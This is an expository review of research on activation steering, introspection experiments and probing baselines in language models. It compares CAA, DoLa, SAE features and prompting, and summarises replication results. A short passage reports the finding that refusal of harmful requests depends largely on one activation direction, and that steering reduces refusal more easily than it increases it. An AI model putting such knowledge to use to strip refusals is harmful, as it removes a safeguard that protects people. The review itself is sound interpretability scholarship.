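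In *How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026), Raj asks how much steering can change behaviour for a fixed loss of ability. Raj tested CAA on the seven original behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. For each model and behaviour, Raj used one set of questions to choose the layer that worked best, counting the effects of both adding and subtracting the vector. Among the strengths that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, Raj then chose the one with the largest effect, separately for each direction of steering. Raj tested these settings, unchanged, on new questions.

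| Allowed loss | Cases with a usable strength | Cases where the behaviour and the budget both held on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point budget, the behavioural effect persisted in 23 of the 24 cases, so nearly all the failures came from the loss of ability. Across all settings, steering raised or lowered the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This is the best evidence here that CAA's average effects are real and repeatable. It doesn't conflict with the reversals that Tan and colleagues found, because Raj also tested averages and didn't count how many individual questions moved the wrong way.

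The 1-point test is also very strict. A setting passes only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is no more than 1 point below zero on every benchmark. If steering changes the outcome on 10% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse, the average doesn't change, but the lower end of the interval is about 1.5 points below zero, so the setting fails. Raj acknowledges that the low pass rate may partly reflect this uncertainty.

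Evidence that steering preserves some of a model's abilities doesn't show that it preserves others. The 3-point settings protected performance on three benchmarks, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. That test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6% on average, and by more with stronger steering.

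### Which behaviours steer consistently?

No behaviour in these studies could be steered reliably in every format. Raj's test shows how much results can change when the model writes a reply instead of choosing a letter. Raj used the settings for the 3-point budget. GPT-5.6 Sol rated replies to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4, and was not told which model had produced them or whether it had been steered.

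| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

**Sycophancy** is the most consistent of the three behaviours in written replies. Subtracting the vector lowers it and adding the vector raises it, as Panickssery and colleagues found in Llama 2. Bas and Novak also list it among the behaviours that steering increased most. But it was one of the worst-performing behaviours in the original multiple-choice test, so a team that selected vectors by multiple choice might have discarded this one. Raj found a larger effect on prompts about language research than on political ones. When Raj built a new vector from one of these subjects and tested it on multiple-choice questions about the other, the model moved in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but the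 effect was statistically clear in only nine.

**Corrigibility** has the best record on multiple-choice questions. The vector had a large effect in both sizes of Llama 2, and Tan and colleagues found that the corresponding dataset was among the more steerable ones. The evidence on written replies is mixed. The vector raised the original ratings by nearly two points, but it changed the likelihoods that Pres and colleagues measured very little.

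Steering can reduce refusal in free text more easily than it can increase it. In the original experiment, adding the vector raised the probability of the refusing answer from 0.74 to 0.89 but left the free-text rating at 4.62. Raj found the same gap, as subtracting the vector reduced refusal slightly but adding it did not increase refusal.

Results for hallucination differ between studies. Compared with a prompt, steering raised hallucination by more than 60 points out of 100 in Bas and Novak's study and by about half a point out of 10 in the original study. In Raj's study, the hallucination rating rose whether the vector was added or subtracted. Strong steering may damage the model's answers, and a judge may then count the resulting errors as hallucinations. That would fit both the large increase at high strengths and the increase in both directions, but neither study tested it. On two-option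 questions from TruthfulQA, where incoherent writing can't affect the score, Raj's hallucination vectors moved the score in the intended direction in seven of eight cases, by 0.04 to 0.09.

Personality traits had the highest average score in Bas and Novak's comparison of behaviour types, 90.8 out of 100, while Hao and colleagues saw no obvious effect on a set of behaviours that included the same five traits. The training data may partly explain the difference, since Hao and colleagues took their vectors from answer letters, and Bas and Novak took theirs from prompts that asked the model to show or avoid the trait. But Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting, not with the model's ordinary replies, so an agreeable chat model could score high for agreeableness even if the vector had no effect. In their own search over steering strengths, personality traits also peaked below formatting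 habits and stock characters such as pirates.

In both of Bas and Novak's analyses, steering vectors did worst at imitating famous people, with an average of 51.4, compared with 89.1 when a prompt named the person. They suggest that a vector can change how a model talks but can't supply the facts of someone's life. For example, a "Marie Curie" vector may make replies sound more scientific without making the model mention radium.

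## Do steering results carry over to other models?

Researchers usually introduce a steering method with results from a few models, often from one family. Raj's tests suggest that the average effects of CAA carry over to other models of similar size, but other methods carry over less consistently. One method's gains nearly vanish outside the family it was first tested on. The claim that a model can notice steering seemed not to hold for an open model, but later work found a weaker version of the effect there.

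*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test so far. The researchers took three methods that had originally been tested on a handful of models and tried them on up to 36 models from 14 families. The models date from 2021 to 2024 and have 1.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters.

### DoLa on ten models

DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) changes how a model picks its next token, without adding a vector. It converts the activation at an earlier layer into next-token probabilities and favours the tokens whose probability has risen most by the final layer:

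score = log(final probability / earlier probability)

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. Between the two layers, the probability of "Sydney" rises from 0.30 to 0.40 and that of "Canberra" from 0.05 to 0.35. The model would normally answer "Sydney", but with DoLa it answers "Canberra", because that probability has grown sevenfold. This works only if a model's factual knowledge raises the probability of the right answer in the later layers, as Chuang and colleagues assumed when they introduced the method.

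The original paper's results all came from the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models on TruthfulQA, measuring how often each model gave the highest probability to the one correct answer in a list. They tried several ranges of earlier layers, then several values of α, a cutoff that discards tokens to which the final layer gives a low probability. The original paper used α = 0.1. The table gives accuracy in percent.

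| Model | Without DoLa | DoLa, α = 0.1 | DoLa, best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 26 | 25 | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 23 | 26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 26 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 29 | 32 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 28 | 35 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 30 | 32 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 37 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 | 34 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 38 | 39 |

With the best settings, DoLa helped two models, made no difference to five and harmed three. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so Qwen 2 7B's two-point drop may be due to chance. On FACTOR, where the model must pick the correct continuation of a news passage, three models improved, four stayed the same and three got worse. Most of those changes were one point, but Llama 7B gained five and Pythia lost three.

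These results are biased in the method's favor, because the team chose the settings that scored best on the test itself. With α = 0.1, no model, including Llama 7B, gained as much as one point on TruthfulQA. Da Silva and colleagues call Llama 7B's improvement substantial, but it depends on setting α to 0, which disables the cutoff.

Da Silva and colleagues also found an error in the original evaluation. An answer's score is normally the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are negative. Chuang and colleagues instead added up DoLa's raw scores, which were all positive, without converting them back into probabilities. If every token scores 1, a 12-token answer beats a 6-token answer regardless of content, which helps on TruthfulQA whenever the correct answer is the longest. Da Silva and colleagues could raise an ordinary model's score without DoLa just by adding a constant to every token's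 score. On Llama 7B, fixing the error lowered another of the benchmark's measures, the share of probability on correct answers, from 0.64 to 0.52. Without DoLa it was 0.41, so about half of the reported gain on that measure disappeared.

DoLa probably fails on the other models because its assumption doesn't hold for them. In the models that Da Silva and colleagues examined, the correct and incorrect answers both have low probabilities until the same late layer, where both rise sharply, so an early layer contains little that would help tell them apart.

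### Function vectors and task vectors

Function vectors and task vectors are both meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. If you show a model "hot, cold; big, small; fast," it will usually continue with "slow". To make a function vector, Todd and colleagues found the attention heads that contribute most to such answers, averaged each head's output over many prompts and added the averages. Adding this vector to the activations should make the model give antonyms without any examples. Hendel and colleagues introduced task vectors. A task vector is the whole activation at one layer when the model processes a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation at the same layer when the model processes a prompt without them.

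Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared each vector's accuracy with the same model's accuracy when given five examples. The table shows the percentage of model-task combinations in which the vector recovered a given share of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
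| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, tuned | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

If five examples get a model to 80%, the vector has to reach 72% to count in the 90% column. With the default settings, function vectors reached that threshold in one case out of five. Tuning raised that to about half, but the tuning was generous. The team tried 64 combinations of strength and number of heads at every layer, or more than 2,000 versions for a model with 32 layers, and kept the best score on 50 word pairs. The percentages don't show how often either method made the model worse, because they don't separate those cases from vectors that did nothing.

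Steering success followed few clear patterns. Many models were hard to steer towards translating out of English. Task vectors worked fairly well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Post-training improved the results of function vectors on average and worsened those of task vectors.

The theory behind function vectors is that a small set of heads handles many such tasks, but whether this holds also depends on the model. In GPT-J, which Todd and colleagues had studied extensively, two of the 448 heads were enough for nearly the best score on capital cities. Mistral 7B v0.3 needed 128 heads before the vector worked at all, and the vector kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' layer counts, vocabulary sizes and other design choices but found nothing that explained which models respond, so for now the only way to know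 whether one of these methods works on a model is to try it.

### The refusal direction

The claim that refusal depends on one direction has carried over better. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that largely controls whether a chat model refuses a harmful request in each of 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Wollschläger and colleagues refined the claim in 2025, finding that this direction is one of several that influence refusal.

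### Anthropic's features on Llama 3.1

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Claude 3 Sonnet and steered the model by strengthening single features. When they asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model suggested walking. After they strengthened a feature for transit infrastructure, it suggested walking across the bridge. Outsiders can't repeat this because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's activations.

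Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, therefore tried the same thing on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with 32,768 features per layer. They reproduced the basic results. One feature in layer 18, automatically labelled as mentions of coffee, responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly to sentences more closely related to coffee. When they strengthened the feature, the model's answer for its favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee. When they weakened it, a sentence about a Brazilian crop at a Swedish breakfast no longer mentioned coffee.

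The effects depended on the layer and strength of the steering. Features in the middle layers worked best, while steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text and steering in late layers tended to do little. A tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2. A feature about coffee and health produced a mention of coffee at strength 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6, and the grammar began to break down at 8.

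Context also affected the features in ways that couldn't be predicted from their labels. A feature labelled as references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee, responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" on its own. Another, in layer 29, was labelled "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

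These are selected examples, so they show that such failures are easy to find, but not how common they are. Ronge and colleagues also used one fixed seed, and with random sampling a small shift in the probabilities can change the output from baseball to soccer. Their SAEs had far fewer features than Anthropic's largest, which had about 34 million, and a smaller SAE is more likely to combine several concepts in one feature. The reproduction supports the claim that features can steer a model other than Claude. The failures are a good reason to test any feature before relying on it, but Claude's features may behave better or worse.

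### Can a model notice an injected concept?

Most steering experiments measure how a vector changes what a model writes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first posted October 2025) tested whether a model can detect an added vector.

Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 words by recording the model's activation after a prompt asking it to talk about the word, then subtracting the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added the word's vector to the activations from just before the question until the end of the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept. Without the requirement on order,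 a trial could count even if the model wrote "oceans" for no clear reason and then inferred from its own text that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. They raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Pretrained models that had not gone through post-training couldn't distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one.

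A researcher then tried the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B and posted the result on an online forum. None of the 400 injection trials met Lindsey's criteria, and none of the 80 control trials produced a false alarm. Weak injections left the text coherent but didn't bring up the concept, while strong ones made the model name the concept in the middle of nonsense. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training.

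### Why the null result can't refute the claim about Claude

Opus 4.1 could detect some injected concepts even if Llama 3.1 405B detects none. The models had different training data and post-training, and Lindsey had already found that other Claude models did worse than Opus 4 and 4.1. A failure on Llama counts against the broader claim that every large model with post-training has this ability. To refute the claim about Opus, someone would have to repeat the experiment on Opus, which only Anthropic can do.

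DoLa's failure on Qwen 2 is likewise no evidence against its gains on the first Llama models. But the scoring error is evidence against those gains, because Da Silva and colleagues found it in the original calculation and corrected it on one of those models.

The forum result is also weak evidence about Llama itself, because all 400 trials used just two concepts, love and text in capitals. Suppose a model always notices 20% of concepts and never notices the rest. It would succeed on 20% of trials with randomly chosen concepts. But there is a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that it would miss both concepts in a two-concept test, and running more trials with the same two concepts wouldn't change that.

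Results can vary widely between concepts within the same model. Macar, Yang and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). The detection rate was at least 32% for 242 of them and lower for the rest. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), Gemma 3 12B identified the position of an injection in 84% of trials for one group of concepts and 18% for another.

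### A later success on the same Llama model

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B and on Qwen3-235B with 821 concepts, including Lindsey's original 50.

| Study | Model | Concepts | Detected and named | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50 | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Forum replication | Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 0 of 400 | 0 of 80 |
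| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 821 | 0.7% to 12.9%, by layer | 0 of 50 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 821 | 1.3% to 13.9%, by layer | 0 of 30 |

Llama claimed to detect an injection in 31.7% of trials at layer 30, its best layer, and in 4.3% at layer 70. The forum replication had mainly used layer 84, with some tests at layers 70, 90 and 100, so it tested the layers where the effect is weakest. At layer 80, Llama named the concept in 0.7% of trials. At that rate, 400 independent trials would give about three successes on average, and no successes about 6% of the time, so the two results barely conflict.

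The success rates aren't directly comparable with Lindsey's, because Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent replies and told their automated grader to accept related ideas, such as "cold" for "snow". These choices make the naming rates higher than they would be under Lindsey's rules. There were no false alarms in 50 control trials, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. The 4.3% at layer 70 could therefore be noise, while the 31.7% at layer 30 is too high to be explained that way.

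Detecting an injection and identifying the injected concept seem to be separate abilities. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald switched off the steering before Qwen began its reply. This hardly changed how often Qwen reported an injection, but from layer 50 onwards it mentioned the right concept much less often. In those layers, Qwen had apparently been naming the concept because the vector made that word more likely during the reply.

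### Introspection or a push towards "yes"?

A steering vector might simply make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors before unrelated questions to which the answer is no, and found no increase in yes answers. A forum post, *Introspection or entropy?*, argues that counting answers is too crude a check. Let the gap be logit(yes) − logit(no), and suppose that an injection raises it by 4 on both of these questions:

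| Question | Gap before | Probability of yes | Gap after | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −10 | 0.00005 | −6 | 0.002 |
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −2 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.88 |

The shift is the same in both cases, but only the second answer changes. The post therefore compares the shifts in the gap directly in 14 open models. On average, the gap shifted only 0.013 more on the detection question than on factual questions (95% confidence interval −0.138 to 0.163). Injections also tended to shift a confident yes towards no. The author concludes that injections mostly make the model less certain, which raises the entropy of its answer, and that the vector then causes the concept's name to appear in the reply.

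The excess varied widely between models. It was 4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and −2.83 for one with 32 billion, so a general loss of certainty doesn't explain every model equally well. Lederman and Mahowald measured the same gap in Llama 405B and Qwen3-235B and got a different result. In their factual controls, injection mostly made "yes" less likely relative to "no", but on the detection question it made "yes" more likely, even in trials where the model then answered "no".

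But Lederman and Mahowald did find a bias towards yes on questions that resembled the detection question. They showed the steered model a transcript of another model and asked whether that other model had received an injection. The steered model had no information about this, yet at many layers it answered yes about as often as it did about itself. At layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen also reported feeling that it had hands in 29% of trials. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is real at such layers. At layers where the model answered yes just as often about another model, its yes answers about itself are poor evidence of introspection.

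A member of the team behind *Latent Introspection* (2026) objected to the forum post because it left the steering on while the model answered. The team instead injects a concept only into an earlier part of the conversation and switches the steering off before the reply, which removes the most direct way for the concept's name to leak. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model they tested usually denied the injection, but its activations contained a clear signal of the injection, which weakened in the final layers. When the prompt accurately explained how such introspection might work, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. A team that tested only the model's replies to the plain prompt would have reported a failure.

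The post also tested whether models' answers depend on which concept is injected. When the 14 models were asked about a named concept, injecting that concept's vector didn't shift any of them significantly further towards "yes" than injecting a distant concept's vector. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models can detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes the wider literature in similar terms, and adds that models can't reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to their input. The open models' ability may be closer to detecting unusual activity than to knowing their own thoughts.

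### Which open models show the effect?

Macar and colleagues found detection without false positives in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B under several prompts. Lindsey is a co-author, so this isn't a fully independent replication, but other researchers can rerun it because the models are open.

They also traced when the ability to detect injections appears in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The pretrained model and the one trained on example replies often claimed to detect injections that hadn't happened. The next stage trained the model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. After that, false alarms fell to nearly zero, but the model still detected some real injections. Its detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 9.8 percentage points, and it both detected and named the concept in 3.5% of trials. So post-training matters, as the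 forum replication suggested, but the ability can also come from post-training by developers other than Anthropic.

In November 2026, *Did I See It or Think It?* extended the test to six models that accept images. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections and 9% of random ones, with no false alarms, but it named the right concept in only 3.3% of trials. Under plain steering, with no question about its thoughts, it produced the word in 8.7%. Gemma 3 27B also detected injections, and of the models that followed the plain-steering prompt, it was the only one that named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than without that question. Whether a study finds identification as well as detection therefore depends on which model it tests.

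## How do results change when stronger baselines are added?

Researchers have retested many probing and steering claims against stronger baselines than the original papers used. A baseline is a result from a simpler method or explanation that the main result has to beat. The reported numbers usually hold up, but the advantage over simpler methods often disappears. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B could name injected concepts, but plain steering made it produce the right word more often. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have lost the most in these comparisons, while probes for simple facts have done well.

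### What does a baseline have to rule out?

A probe that answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy is better than guessing, but there are several possible reasons for this.

| Other explanation | Baseline that tests it |
|---|---|
| Luck | Guessing, or always choosing the most common answer |
| The probe learned the task by itself | The same probe trained on random labels |
| The answer is already visible in the text | A classifier that sees only the words, or the same probe on a model with random weights |
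| Something cheaper works as well | Prompting, or an ordinary probe instead of a complicated one |

Raj compared steering vectors with random vectors of the same length, which are the steering equivalent of guessing. Baselines of this kind can be surprisingly strong, as Roger's untrained probes were on some easy datasets.

The right baseline depends on the claim. A company that wants an alarm needs to know whether a cheaper method would work as well. To support the claim that a model has learned to represent sentiment, a researcher needs to show that an untrained model doesn't give the same result.

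### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task from almost any activations that identify the words. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising which label goes with which word, so a high score shows how much the probe can memorise. They then calculated

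selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, for 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural network is the most accurate probe, but it learns arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones, so its extra 0.1 points of accuracy are weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on arbitrary ones, can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective.

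*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because their random labels don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible model is one that memorises words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its new method, which uses a prompt in place of a classifier, scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. By that measure it looked like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had shown the opposite. Activations contain the identity of the word, which is all a probe needs to look up its random label, whereas control tasks assume that activations contain nothing about those labels.

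*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how few bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples to learn the task scores worse than one that needs few, even if both end up equally accurate. Researchers also don't have to tune the probe's size to make it selective.

Memorising words is less of a problem for most truth probes, because no probe can do better than 50% on unseen statements if each statement in the dataset gets its own random label. A confound is a more likely problem, and researchers can adapt control tasks to test for one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning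 succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Probing a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

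*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It lists methods that have produced plausible findings on networks with random weights:

- **Saliency maps**, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to the model, can look just as sensible after someone randomises the weights.
- **Probes** can recover linguistic information from random embeddings with high accuracy.
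- **SAEs** find features that seem to have clear meanings.
- **Circuit discovery**, which looks for a small part of the network that does a given job, can find many incompatible circuits.
- **Causal abstraction**, which matches parts of a network to the steps of an algorithm, can find a match in a network that has never learned the algorithm.

The paper proposes a significance test. You apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as probe accuracy. Then you apply the same method to B random versions of the network and calculate

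p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

In one example, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 movie-review sentences and trained a linear probe for sentiment at every layer. They did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. If seven of the copies match the trained model, the p-value is 8/101, or 0.079, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. If none do, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 copies.

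Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. This makes sense because a random network still turns "terrible" into roughly the same vector each time, and the average over the sentence keeps some trace of that vector. A probe can learn that this trace goes with bad reviews, much as a simple word counter would.

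This result means that a probe's accuracy on this task isn't evidence that BERT computed the sentiment, though BERT's activations may still contain information about sentiment. The later layers were further ahead of the random copies than the earlier layers were, so a larger experiment might find a difference.

Results also depend on which random network is used as the baseline. Another experiment used probes to predict the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small 2023 model. The baseline kept the model's trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the output of the last random layer still explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end of the network. So the model does learn some geography in its layers, but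 much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

Truth probes for simple facts do well when compared with a random-weights baseline. The probes of Bao and colleagues did little better than chance on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing only the other weights would make the test harder, because the word vectors for "dog" and "mammal" may already be related.

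### AxBench compares steering with prompting

Until 2025, most steering papers compared a new method with no steering or with one or two other vectors. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) added the obvious baseline of asking the model for the desired output. They tested two chat models from 2024, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each.

For each layer, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the labels of public SAE features, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge. GPT-4o-mini generated training examples for each concept, and each method that needed training used at most 144 of them. They then tested whether the steered model could follow ordinary instructions while including the concept in its replies. For each concept, they used five instructions to choose among 14 steering strengths and another five to test the chosen strength.

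A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. The score is 0 if any rating is 0, as when a vector makes a model repeat "bridge" endlessly.

They also tested how well each method detected whether a passage contained the concept. The table gives averages over both models and all the layers.

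| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning by small edits to activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning with small added matrices | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that trains one vector to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean-difference direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
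| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts only | 0.914 | not applicable |

Prompting was far better at steering than the mean-difference direction or the SAE features. The gap was larger in the 9B model, where prompting scored about 1.07. The mean-difference direction beat the SAE feature on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half a win, but this lead was much smaller than prompting's lead over both.

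Mean difference and linear probes were best at detection, but a classifier that only counted words (last row of the table) did nearly as well. It scored 0.914, and its gain over guessing was 94% of the mean-difference direction's. Most of what the probes detected was therefore visible in the text. The positive examples came from a model that had been told to include the concept, so the words often reveal it.

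The results also confirm that methods that are good at detection aren't necessarily good at steering. The linear probe was one of the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, reached a similar conclusion with a different design. They tried to make four models mention ten simple topics, such as yoga and coffee, in reply to 210 open-ended prompts. Their probes classified the topics with 100% accuracy, but steering with the probes worked less well than steering with the logit lens, a method that uses the model's own output vocabulary to interpret activations. When they also considered how coherent the text was, prompting did better than every method that changed activations.

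### Did later work close the gap?

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels partly explained the SAE results. The labels came from an automatic process that tends to describe single words and miss broader ideas. If a feature labelled "coffee" responds to beans, using it to steer toward coffee will fail however good the SAE is.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation on Gemma-2-9B. They first took 100 random features with their original labels and got low scores, which reproduced the AxBench result for SAEs. To replace the labels, they then ran the model on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active on posts with a particular tag. They discarded rare tags and features with little influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

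On several of the sites, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. LoRA averaged 0.59 on the 9B model there, more than three times the SAE features' score but only a little over half of prompting's. Jørgensen and Hansen agree that prompting remains better.

Some of the improvement may come from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, probably because "baseball" is easier to work into a reply than many automatic labels. However, the gap between steering and prompting on the concept rating nearly closed, which easier concepts alone wouldn't explain. Choosing a strength for each feature is unlikely to explain much of the improvement either. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that this helps their method, and they say AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept.

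The more important difference is how the two studies chose concepts. AxBench sampled concepts from the automatic labels of SAE features and scored every one, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched many pairs of features and tags and kept the best. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE will contain a good feature for a given concept. This may also explain why choosing features with labelled examples helped Jørgensen and Hansen but didn't help in AxBench, which needed a feature for every concept in its sample.

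The simple baseline also outperformed SAEs in at least one later comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a test in which Llama-3.1-8B had to reply in a chosen language. Steering with a mean-difference direction on the ordinary activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for a direction built from SAE features. The two methods steered at different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

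ReFT-r1 came closest to prompting among the methods that add a vector. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, it scored 0.633, against 0.698 for prompting. In the 9B model, it reached only about half of prompting's score. Training a vector to change the output clearly works better than averaging activations, but larger models also follow prompts better, which raises the baseline.

### Do SAE features make better probes?

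SAEs might still be useful for reading a model. If each feature corresponds to one concept, a probe that uses a few features should need less data and be more robust than one that uses thousands of raw activation values. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from grammar to recognising front-page headlines.

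For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five ordinary methods on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. The main results are for Gemma-2-9B, and they repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

With so many methods, one will often score best on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by choosing the method with the best score on separate validation data and only then checking its test score. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Suppose an ordinary probe scores 0.90 on both the validation and test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on the validation data and 0.88 on the test data. They would choose the SAE probe, so including it would lower the test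 score from 0.90 to 0.88.

With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples or making one class rare. SAE probes were chosen on up to 40 datasets under these conditions, but the average score still didn't improve. Ordinary logistic regression also did better than SAE probes when up to half of the training labels were wrong, and when the test texts differed from the training texts.

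One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded to the English words rather than the idea of a living room.

These results conflicted with a 2024 report by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who had found a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. Their SAE probes used feature values from only the last token of a text, while Bricken and colleagues had used each feature's highest value across all tokens.

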